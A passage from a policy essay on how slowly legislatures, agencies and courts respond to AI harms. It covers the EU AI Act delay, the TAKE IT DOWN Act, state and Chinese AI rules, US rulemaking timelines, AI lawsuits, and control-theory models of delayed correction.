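The Commission wanted the start date to depend on its own confirmation that the standards were ready. The Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

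The postponement has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date doesn't reduce those demands. People who think the duties are necessary have the opposite complaint, that job applicants and borrowers will wait another sixteen months for these protections. Many will wait longer, because outside the public sector, a system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design.

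The Omnibus also shows that the EU can legislate fairly quickly. It took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, while the original Act took 1,198. The Omnibus was a much smaller piece of legislation, and the approaching deadline put pressure on everyone. During negotiations, the Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban applies from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It could start within months because it didn't have to wait for the missing standards.

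### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In late 2017, an anonymous Reddit user began posting pornographic videos in which software had put the faces of actresses on other women's bodies. Virginia and California passed laws against such material in 2019. Members of Congress began proposing bills on deepfakes in 2018, but for years none that dealt with intimate images became law. By then, cheap apps let teenagers make fake nude pictures of their classmates. A 14-year-old girl in Texas became a victim in October 2023. Snapchat removed the pictures nearly nine months later, after a call from Senator Ted Cruz's office.

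Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it without opposition that December, but House leaders cut it from a year-end spending bill, and it expired when that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February, the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19. Criminal penalties for publishing nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, took effect immediately. Platforms had a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request.

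The length of this process depends heavily on the starting point.

| Counted from | To signature (May 2025) | To platform duties (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Second introduction, January 2025 | 4 months | 16 months |
| First introduction, June 2024 | 11 months | 23 months |
| The Texas case, October 2023 | 1 year 7 months | 2 years 7 months |
| The first videos, late 2017 | about 7½ years | about 8½ years |

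The response time for the federal removal system was at least eight and a half years, counted from the first videos, though a legislative database would show only the four months in the top row. State laws gave some victims a partial remedy much earlier. Roughly six and a half of those years passed before Cruz and Klobuchar introduced their bill, so even an immediate vote would have left most of the delay. The bill was also about as easy to pass as legislation gets. It was narrow, the victims it covered were sympathetic, and almost nobody in Congress voted against it.

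Any estimate of how long AI laws typically take has the same problem. Hung and colleagues note that several federal AI provisions took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and give examples of 664, 445 and 435 days. They chose these to illustrate slow cases, so the figures are not averages. None of these provisions regulates AI companies. The slowest concerns research fellowships in hydrology and mentions AI as a possible topic, and another provides AI training for government purchasing officials. Most bills never pass, and even a proper average would leave them out.

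### Congress in December 2026

Congress has found a general AI law much harder to pass. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that sought to curb state AI laws and promised Congress a proposal for a national one. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) reported in March that experts doubted a broad law would pass that year because the Republican majority was very thin and an election was coming. The White House released its proposed framework later that month, but Congress had not passed a broad AI law by early December 2026.

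The most persistent dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies want a single national standard. Senators rejected a broad version 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), and supporters failed in 2025 to attach preemption to either the budget law or the annual defense law. Adam Thierer told Roll Call that the main objection was "you can't preempt something with nothing". Delay makes the dispute harder to settle because each new state law adds to those a federal law would have to displace.

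Concern about AI rose sharply in the autumn, but Congress did not change its schedule. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate, but warned that regulation might not come quickly. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By the end of the month, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

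Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They can control the agenda from January 2027, but they need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate and lack the two thirds of each chamber required to override a presidential veto. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, but some Republicans favor regulation, and members of both parties have formed an AI caucus in the House to help write bills.

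AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that there was no clear consensus on the core ideas for a law. Lawmakers also hadn't agreed on preemption or on whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. If the new Congress passed a general law within a year and gave companies a one-year phase-in, as Congress did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the duties would begin around the start of 2029.

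Narrower provisions can pass sooner when they are attached to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules in that month's defense act on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. A year later, lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports to the next defense act. This approach gives an AI measure a deadline and a majority it might not have had alone, but the measure can also be dropped, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act was from a spending bill.

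### State laws

States have passed AI laws while Congress argued about them. A bill becomes law when the governor signs it, but it can take effect the same day or more than a year later.

| Law | Subject | Signed | In effect | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 | Use of AI in therapy | August 2025 | August 2025 | None |
| California SB 53 | Safety disclosures by large developers | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 3 months |
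| New York RAISE Act | Safety duties of large developers | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | About 12 months |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination by AI in employment | August 9, 2024 | January 1, 2026 | Nearly 17 months |

California and New York regulate largely the same companies, but New York's law takes effect a year later. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after they had agreed to change it. Those changes became final in 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, published that year by Mondaq, reported a start date of January 2027. California's law was introduced in January 2025, and its duties became binding a year later. The process took almost two years if counted from SB 1047, an earlier bill that covered similar ground and was vetoed.

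Illinois's ban on chatbots acting as therapists needs little preparation, whereas employers covered by the state's other law may need time to find out which of their hiring tools use AI and whether those tools discriminate. But the employers' new duties came too late for applicants whom those tools treated unfairly in 2025.

News 5 Cleveland reported after the November 2026 election that Ohio had no substantial AI regulation and that eight AI bills were waiting in the House Technology and Innovation Committee. Lawmakers had until mid-December to act. One bipartisan bill would penalize developers whose chatbots encourage self-harm. The committee's Republican chairman, Thad Claggett, said that none of the bills was ready for a vote and that he did not want "some law that's got to be immediately amended". Christine Cockley, a Democrat who sponsored the self-harm bill, suspected that technology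 companies were spending money to delay it.

Claggett's caution is easier to defend after the Omnibus, since the EU had to amend its high-risk rules before they applied. But legislators who wait for a bill that will never need changing may wait indefinitely, and in the meantime people whom a narrow rule would have protected go without that protection. A chairman who holds back all eight bills also keeps his colleagues from deciding whether one is good enough.

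### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulated AI companions faster than any of these bodies passed a general AI law. On December 27, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users. The public had about a month to comment. The rules took effect on July 15, 2026, 200 days after the draft. Shortly before that date, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents. The regulator had moved faster in 2023, when its rules on generative AI took effect about four months after the draft.

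An agency made these rules, so they avoided most of the steps that slow a statute, such as votes in two chambers. The fair comparison is with rulemaking by Western agencies. China's statutes can be slow too. The government put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but the country still had none by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration is also fast partly because there is no elected opposition or independent court that could stop a bad rule, and voters elsewhere may want to keep those protections.

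### Whether experts expect governments to keep up

For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues put the question to specialists in European AI policy in mid-2024. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreements among experts rather than push them toward consensus. They invited 203 people, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. The first round had 22 respondents: eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other nonprofits, five policymakers and two people from industry.

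Eighty-one percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI development over the next ten years would outpace governments and leave gaps in regulation. The rest were neutral. Eighty-six percent considered such an outcome undesirable.

The result is weaker than the percentage suggests. It represents about 18 people. The researchers chose them for their expertise in AI policy, and they may have been more worried than those who didn't reply. The statement also concerns gaps in regulation, which can exist without serious harm. One respondent rejected the premise, arguing that new technologies must adapt to the values set out in law, so law need not follow each invention. Another accepted that AI spreads faster than governments can understand its effects, but said democracies are slow because they have to consult all groups in society. That respondent wanted quicker methods that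 kept the safeguards.

In the second round, the researchers asked what would keep regulation up to date. Two thirds of respondents rated sufficient resources for the authorities that enforce the AI Act as very important, the highest share for any option. Only a third gave that rating to a technology-neutral definition of AI, although such wording is a standard European way to make laws last. Two years later, the EU had to postpone the Act's high-risk duties because standards and authorities were not ready in time.

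## How long agencies and courts take

China's internet regulator took 200 days to turn its draft on AI companions into binding rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace-safety standards in the United States, has on average spent four and a half years preparing a proposal and another three years and three months turning it into a final standard. These averages come from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

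Both regulators were engaged in rulemaking, the procedure an agency uses to write binding rules under powers granted by statute. An American law on AI would probably depend on rulemaking too, because Congress often sets the aim and leaves the details to an agency. The time the agency needs would then add to the time Congress takes.

### From evidence to a final rule

OSHA rulemaking starts with evidence of a problem, which may come from a petition, an accident or the agency's own research. OSHA then has to show that employers can comply, both technically and financially, and courts expect it to do so for each industry. Its staff visit workplaces to find out, but they generally need the employer's permission. Developing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year.

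Staff also draft the text and estimate its costs, its benefits and its effects on small firms. If the draft would significantly affect the economy or raise new legal questions, it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that has up to 90 days to review it. The agency then publishes the proposal and takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, though a complex proposal may stay open for 180 days.

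After that, the agency answers the comments, revises the rule and its analyses, and sends them back to OIRA for up to another 90 days of review. Once the agency publishes the final rule, opponents can challenge it in court. Judges can strike a rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. An agency that expects a lawsuit therefore has good reason to spend longer justifying the rule.

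GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 12 rules that OIRA had reviewed and found that the reviews had changed ten of them, five in the binding text. One change cut the time that makers of dietary supplements must keep samples from three years to two. Whether that improved the rule depends on how often investigators need older samples.

### How long rules have taken

Estimates of how long rulemaking usually takes differ widely. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports figures from Public Citizen, a consumer group that thinks the process is too slow. *What Regulatory Ossification* comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that disagrees.

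| Source | Rules covered | Usual time | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, workplace study | 58 significant OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | 7 years 9 months (average) | 15 months to 19 years |
| GAO, case studies | 16 rules from four agencies, 2006–2008 | About 4 years (average) | About 1 year to nearly 14 |
| Legal Planet | Economically significant rules | About 2½ years (average) | Almost 4 years at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
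| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | 401 days (median) | 46 percent under a year; 11 percent over five years |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. A few very long cases raise an average but barely move a median. Cato also starts counting when a rule first appears on the government's official agenda, and agencies may have been working on it for years by then. Many of the rules it counts come from the agency that runs Medicare, where the median was just over a year and major rules include routine yearly payment updates. For OSHA, Cato reports even slower rulemaking than GAO does, with four rules in ten years that took an average of a decade each.

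GAO's average leaves out standards that OSHA never finished. When GAO reported in 2012, OSHA was still working on a silica dust standard it had begun in 1997. Some finished standards did not last. The fastest of the 58, a mass update of chemical exposure limits, took 15 months, and a court later threw it out. OSHA spent more than eight years on an ergonomics rule, and Congress canceled it within months.

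Such delays can be deadly. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee that a federal safety board had called for an OSHA rule on combustible dust. Two years later, there was still no rule, and a sugar-dust explosion in Georgia killed 14 workers.

A rule on advanced AI would be new, and wealthy companies would probably fight it, so it would resemble an OSHA rule more than a Medicare update. Still, an agency can write a rule on a new technology in less than a decade. One of GAO's 16 cases, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule on human space flight, took just under two years.

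### What licensing AI models would involve

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine what these steps would mean if developers needed government approval to release their most capable models. Both work at organizations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They favor such controls but expect the procedure to be one of the main obstacles.

No existing agency has clear general authority to stop the release of an AI model, so Congress would have to grant that authority before an agency could act. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal.

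Once the new agency had its powers, two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a 60-day comment period could take 240 days. Designing the safety tests, writing the rule and answering the comments would take more time. The agency would also have to justify each test, and the evidence for a test might change within months.

A second procedure would apply to the information that developers submit. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs White House approval to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency has to explain why it needs the answers, publish two notices, take comments and wait for a decision. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. They seem to have left the final 60-day review out of their total.

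The agency would have to repeat this clearance whenever a new test required new information from developers. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would more than quadruple in 268 days. If the new test also required changing the licensing rule, the agency would need another round of rulemaking.

This is close to a worst case. The agency can seek paperwork clearance while the public is commenting on the rule. The act exempts product samples and facts that government employees observe directly, so an agency that tested models itself might need fewer clearances. An agency may also skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. The court of appeals in Washington accepted a good-cause claim for a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' certificates on security grounds, but a trial judge rejected one for the pandemic mask mandate on public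 transportation.

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this procedure. Careful drafting of rules might achieve some of the same effect. A rule that names a test and a passing score could be out of date before it takes effect. A rule that forbids releasing a model able to give substantial help in building a biological weapon could outlast several generations of tests, but it would leave developers less certain of what they had to prove.

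### Staff, priorities and the Supreme Court

Agencies that follow similar procedures still work at very different speeds, so procedure can't be the only factor. Another is how much the president wants the rule. According to the Cato Institute, the Obama administration completed 61 major rules under its new banking and health-care laws from the end of 2010 to the end of 2012. At OSHA, by contrast, people interviewed by GAO said that a push to finish one standard took staff away from several others.

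Agencies also write rules faster when they already know the industry. Federal mine inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, so the agency that writes mine-safety rules already knows a lot about conditions underground. OSHA often has to arrange visits before it can begin its analysis. A new AI regulator would be in a position similar to OSHA's unless Congress gave it the right to examine developers' systems.

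It would also need people who could understand what they found. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) warn that a law requiring audits creates only the appearance of oversight if it provides no money for experts to evaluate them. Congress would have little evidence on which to base the budget. When GAO asked agencies in 2009 how much staff time their rules took, the agencies had almost no systematic data.

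Two Supreme Court decisions have changed what agencies can do with their powers. The first, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute since 1984. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Mark and Scher explain that judges can still give weight to an agency's view, depending partly on how consistent it has been. This puts a regulator at a disadvantage if it needs to change its view as the technology changes.

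*Loper Bright* matters most where an agency wants to apply an old statute, such as one from the 1970s, to AI. Congress could restore much of the flexibility that *Chevron* provided by explicitly giving the agency discretion, but it would have to pass a new AI law or amend the old statute to do so.

The second decision, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on June 29, lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. Congress had allowed presidents to remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The FTC enforces consumer-protection law, including against companies that make deceptive claims about AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the vote was 6 to 3, and members of dozens of similar bodies probably now lack protection as well. In a separate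 case that day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve.

Presidents can now replace commissioners who disagree with them, which could speed up an AI rule or, just as easily, stop it. Companies may hesitate to spend money complying with a rule that the next president could reverse. Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before a commission acts, but the Congressional Research Service cautions that such requirements might leave an agency slow or unable to act.

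### Two AI lawsuits

Courts can apply existing law without waiting for Congress or an agency, but only once someone sues. According to federal judiciary statistics, the median time from filing to trial in a civil case has recently been roughly three years, and an appeal typically adds most of another year. Only about one case in a hundred reaches trial. Judges decide many of the others on written arguments, and the parties often settle.

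In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco for copying their books to train its Claude models. The main question in the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, was whether the copying was fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books.

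Thirteen months is quick for a suit of this size, but the settlement resolved little beyond the piracy. Other judges don't have to follow Alsup's opinion on training, because he is a trial judge. Two days after he gave it, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case. Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, and that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments.

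Megan Garcia filed the other suit. Her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a companion app, and that October she sued the company and Google in federal court in Florida. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

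No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death, but the company changed its product while the case was pending. In November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son died, it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That was faster than most of the statutes covered so far. Other families had also sued by then, and legislators and regulators were pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed to her suit alone.

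### The case for relying on general law

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks courts are better placed than legislatures to deal with new technology. His *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at, then fear, then regulate inventions such as the printing press, the elevator and now ChatGPT. He argues that lawmakers who act during the fearful stage have to guess how the technology will develop, and that large companies have the most influence over what they write. He also argues that rulemaking has become so burdensome that agencies avoid it and rely on informal guidance, leaving old rules in place. The Cato Institute, which also wants fewer rules, disputes that last point.

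Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as the rules on negligence, fraud and contracts. Much of this is common law, which judges develop case by case. Its standards are often broad, such as "reasonable care", so courts can apply them to machines that nobody imagined when the standards arose. His essay with Frazier gives the example of defamation. A company can be liable for publishing a falsehood that damages someone's reputation, whether a person or a model wrote it. They add that lawsuits reveal facts about how products fail that legislators could not have known beforehand.

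The best evidence for this view is that existing law applies to AI from the first day. Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, points to Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and held the airline negligent under existing law, about fifteen months after the passenger had relied on the chatbot's advice.

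Some statutes contain similarly broad duties. American employers must keep workplaces free of recognized hazards, even those no specific standard covers. GAO describes how OSHA used this duty in 2009 to cite a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed one of its workers. OSHA had no standard on crowds, and writing one might have taken years.

People may not know for years what a broad standard requires. Congress wrote the Copyright Act of 1976 to cover media "now known or later developed", but Dickinson and Frazier acknowledge that courts have struggled to apply it to AI. Judges Alsup and Chhabria gave their conflicting opinions two and a half years after ChatGPT's public release. In that time, companies trained many more models, and authors couldn't tell whether they had a right to payment. Congress could at least answer the main question directly in a new statute, though courts would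 have to interpret that too and some uncertainty would remain.

Settlements weaken the argument further. If the parties settle before trial, the evidence may stay private and later courts get no precedent. Garcia's suit shows that the threat of liability can still change a product, but it gave other chatbot makers little guidance on how safe a product has to be.

Courts have the most difficulty with harms that have no obvious plaintiff. Federal courts hear a case only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused. Employers can legally hire fewer junior programmers because of AI, so a graduate who can't find work as a result has nobody to sue. An applicant rejected by a biased AI tool may have a good claim but never learn that the employer used one. People who gradually lose the habit of thinking for themselves could hardly prove which product caused it.

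Class actions help where many people each suffer a small, provable loss. The Anthropic settlement covered nearly half a million books, and most of their authors would never have sued alone. Harms that develop slowly are often too hard to trace for even a class action to work.

Dickinson and Frazier answer the complaint about speed by saying that slowness "can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in mistakes". This is persuasive where a court can later compensate the victim, as it could with the airline passenger, but much less so where the damage is permanent. They do accept temporary, narrowly written statutes for new risks that affect society as a whole, so their position is closer to their opponents' than the titles of the papers suggest.

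### Regulatory debt

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart argue that the United States got into its present trouble by relying on old law. They compare the problem to "technical debt", which programmers build up when they meet a deadline by taking shortcuts that make the code messy and each later change harder. Regulatory debt builds up when officials deal with a new technology through laws written for other purposes and industries.

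Privacy is their main example. In 1973, a federal advisory committee proposed a general code for personal data that would let people see and correct their own records. Congress put those principles into a law the next year but applied it only to federal agencies. It later passed narrow laws for particular kinds of data. In 1988, for example, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. When business moved online in the 1990s, the FTC had to rely largely on its general power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. AI companies now train their models on data from markets that Congress never properly regulated.

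They see the same habit in how the government has dealt with AI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. Rulemaking could not have moved that fast. But the public had no chance to comment, and the episode produced no general rule for other companies to follow.

Ramzanali and Lenhart's evidence is historical and doesn't measure the harm the debt has done. A general privacy law from 1974 might have aged badly, as Dickinson would expect. The video-rental law fits both views. Dickinson could call it a brittle rule tied to one technology, and Ramzanali and Lenhart treat it as a patch that left everything else unprotected. All three distrust narrow fixes, but Dickinson would let judges extend general principles, while Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create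 an expert agency with power over safety testing, competition and data.

Such an agency could act for people who have no lawsuit to bring. But if Congress created it by the start of 2028 and hiring staff took a year, it might not finish its first major rule until 2031 at the average pace Public Citizen found, or until around the end of 2036 at OSHA's pace. Until then, people harmed by AI would have to rely mainly on state laws and on the general law that Ramzanali and Lenhart consider inadequate.

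## When a delayed response comes too late

Whether a first major AI rule in 2031 or 2036 would come too late depends on how much the harm grows before then and whether a remedy can still undo it.

### Growth during a delay

If a harm doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*R*/*d*</sup> during a response time of *R* months. The table uses response times of 20 months and 40 months, the latter being about as long as the EU's AI Act took from proposal to entry into force.

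| Doubling time | Growth in 40 months | Growth in 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 4 months | 1,000 times | 32 times |

When a harm grows exponentially, halving the response time reduces the growth factor to its square root. That helps most where growth is fastest, but a harm that doubles every four months would still grow 32-fold in 20 months, compared with 1,024-fold in 40. To keep a harm from more than doubling, an institution has to respond within one doubling time.

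The doubling time for a harm has to come from data on the harm itself, such as complaints, injuries or lost earnings. METR's time horizon doubles roughly every four months, like the harm in the bottom row, but doubling the horizon doesn't double the number of people who lose money or work. Even the share of American workers using generative AI would grow only 2.5 times in 40 months at its recent pace. Harm can also grow faster than capability for a while, for example if a model becomes just good enough for fraud and many criminals start using it at once.

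In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the term "control lag" for when important changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess them and respond. They caution that control lag alone doesn't show that safeguards fail. An existing restriction may already cover the change, or a company may hold the new system back until the safeguards are ready. For example, a hospital that receives a new model every month may be adequately protected if a doctor has to check and sign every prescription.

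### When adoption levels off

Nothing can keep doubling in a limited population. If 20 percent of firms use a product, the share can double twice but not a third time. Adoption often follows an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first, steepest when half the population has adopted, and flat near the end.

Suppose institutions begin to respond when 10 percent of firms use a harmful product, and the remedy takes seven years. The table applies the standard logistic S-curve to three speeds of adoption. All the inputs are illustrative. Around a fifth of American firms use AI, which is still too few to show which curve adoption will follow.

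| Time for adoption to rise from 10 to 90 percent | Adoption when the remedy arrives | Average adoption during the seven years | Adoption at the remedy if the response starts at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 34 percent | 20 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 years | 71 percent | 36 percent | 31 percent |
| 4 years | Nearly 100 percent | 70 percent | 98 percent |

In the slowest case, two thirds of firms have not yet adopted the product when the law arrives, so the law can still shape how they adopt it. In the fastest case, almost every firm already uses the product and would have to change its existing practices.

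The ceiling also limits the extra damage that faster adoption can do. Adoption is five times as fast in the fastest case as in the slowest, but average adoption over the seven years, a rough measure of how many people the harm reaches, is only three and a half times as high.

As the last column shows, noticing the problem at 2 percent instead of 10 gains nearly eight years if adoption is slow, but only a year and a half if it is fast. Better monitoring is therefore a good answer to slow change, but it helps little with rapid change unless the response also becomes quicker.

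### Correcting from old information

Much regulation consists of repeated adjustments. An agency might count fraudulent advertisements, assign investigators in proportion to the count, and then count again. If the counts are out of date, the agency will assign too few investigators while fraud is growing and too many once it starts to fall.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through feedback, sets a limit on this method. In *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove that if a quantity grows exponentially at a rate *r*, a correction proportional to a past observation cannot stabilize it when the delay is 1/*r* or longer, however strong the correction is. The limit, 1/*r*, is about 1.44 times the quantity's doubling time.

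A short argument gives the same limit. Let *y* be the size of the problem, *T* the delay and *g* the strength of the correction. At time *t*, the problem changes at the rate

*r* · *y*(*t*) − *g* · *y*(*t* − *T*).

1. Without a delay, the problem shrinks whenever *g* is larger than *r*.
2. A longer delay makes the problem swing up and down. At the longest delay the correction can tolerate, the swings neither grow nor fade, so *y* follows a steady wave, cos(*ωt*), where *ω* is the speed of the swings.
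3. Putting this wave into the equation gives two conditions, *g* cos(*ωT*) = *r* and *g* sin(*ωT*) = *ω*.
4. Dividing one by the other gives tan(*ωT*) = *ω*/*r*.
5. An angle between zero and 90 degrees, measured in radians, is always smaller than its tangent. So *ωT* is smaller than *ω*/*r*, and *T* is smaller than 1/*r*.

Only a correction barely stronger than the growth can tolerate a delay close to this limit. Stronger corrections must act on more recent information. One twice as strong as the growth tolerates a delay of 0.87 doubling times, and one five times as strong tolerates 0.40. When the delay is too long, a weak correction never catches up, while a strong one overshoots in ever larger swings.

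The limit is about seven years for a problem that doubles every five years, about 17 months for one that doubles every year, and about six months for one that doubles every four months. An agency that always acted on figures 40 months old could control only the slowest of these problems.

The limit does not apply to a ban, because a ban's strength does not depend on an old count. If people obey it, it stops the growth however large the problem has become. The limit also does not apply to a standing duty, such as a fine for each fraudulent advertisement, because the duty covers every new case automatically. The harm still grows while either measure is being passed, but the delay does not weaken the measure once it is in force.

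Kunisch and Rodrigues develop another approach, which is to act on a forecast. They estimate the present state, then use the growth rate and the corrections already made but not yet in effect to calculate how large the problem will be when a new correction takes effect. If the forecast is right, the correction will be the right size. But errors grow with the delay. Officials who thought a harm doubled every five months would prepare for 256 times as much after 40 months. If it really doubled every four months, they would face 1,024 times as much.

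Looking at the trend in past observations, not just the latest one, also helps. In *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018) report an earlier proof that covers every linear controller. For a single quantity growing at rate *r*, the best such controller can handle any delay from zero up to 2/*r*, or about 2.9 doubling times. This limit applies to a controller that must work without knowing the length of the delay. A forecast made for one known delay can exceed it, but legislators seldom know in advance how long a bill will take.

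These equations assume that growth would otherwise continue without end. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, instead models a population in which the share of rule-breakers can't exceed 100 percent. An institution punishes more often as rule-breaking rises, but it relies on out-of-date figures. With no delay, rule-breaking settles at a steady level. Beyond a critical delay, the system cycles between lax enforcement and crackdown, though the swings stay within bounds. The more abruptly the institution switches from tolerance to punishment, the shorter the critical delay.

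Itkin also simulated 240 software agents on a network. When agents broke the rules as soon as enforcement looked weak, every run without a delay was stable, but 96 percent of runs with a delay of eight steps or more went into large swings. No run did so when the agents' behavior was fixed. Itkin calls the underlying equation "a caricature, not a forecast" and cites another model in which delay leaves the population stable. These results are not evidence about a real regulator, but they suggest that slow enforcement will work worst against people who watch the enforcer and adapt quickly, as professional fraudsters do.

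### Reversible harm and lock-in

Suppose a harm costs a billion dollars a year and the remedy comes six months late. If the remedy stops the harm completely, the delay costs half a billion dollars. If the harm became locked in during those six months and lasts another 30 years, the same delay costs about 30 billion.

The harm from waiting therefore grows steadily until lock-in and then jumps. In the adoption example, suppose the change becomes irreversible once half of firms have adopted the product. Starting from 10 percent, adoption reaches that point in ten, five or two years, depending on its speed. A response that takes seven years arrives in time only in the slowest case. If firms could drop the product at any point, the response would be worth having even in the fastest case.

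Some developments are plainly hard to reverse. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research as irreversible because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. Many cases are less clear. A company can withdraw an AI hiring tool in a day, but an employer that dismissed its experienced recruiters may need years before it can manage without the tool.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In the model, AI can spread through many sectors, and some of them can no longer switch back if a disaster reveals that it is harmful. The paper's example is secondary schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after teachers saw that students were learning less. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. The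 best course in the model is to adopt gradually, beginning where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up once the danger looks remote.

They also find that adoption should often be slower when the technology improves faster. They assume that damage grows with capability, so a fast-improving technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Its long-run benefits are also so large that a short delay gives up relatively little. However, in the early years, faster improvement can justify faster adoption, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. The finding also holds only if the damage outweighs the benefits once a disaster has happened.

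Most importantly, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harms show up only when people use AI, and sooner the more widely they use it, so people learn nothing by waiting.

A small example shows how much depends on reversibility in his model, which has two periods. Let AI bring a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it turns out to be harmful, damage of 3. Let the second period count 90 percent as much as the first. If adoption is reversible, immediate full adoption is best as long as the probability of harm is below about 49 percent. If it is irreversible, that figure falls to about 21 percent. (The condition for the reversible case in the January 2024 draft has a sign error, so the 49 percent comes from the draft's payoff formula.)

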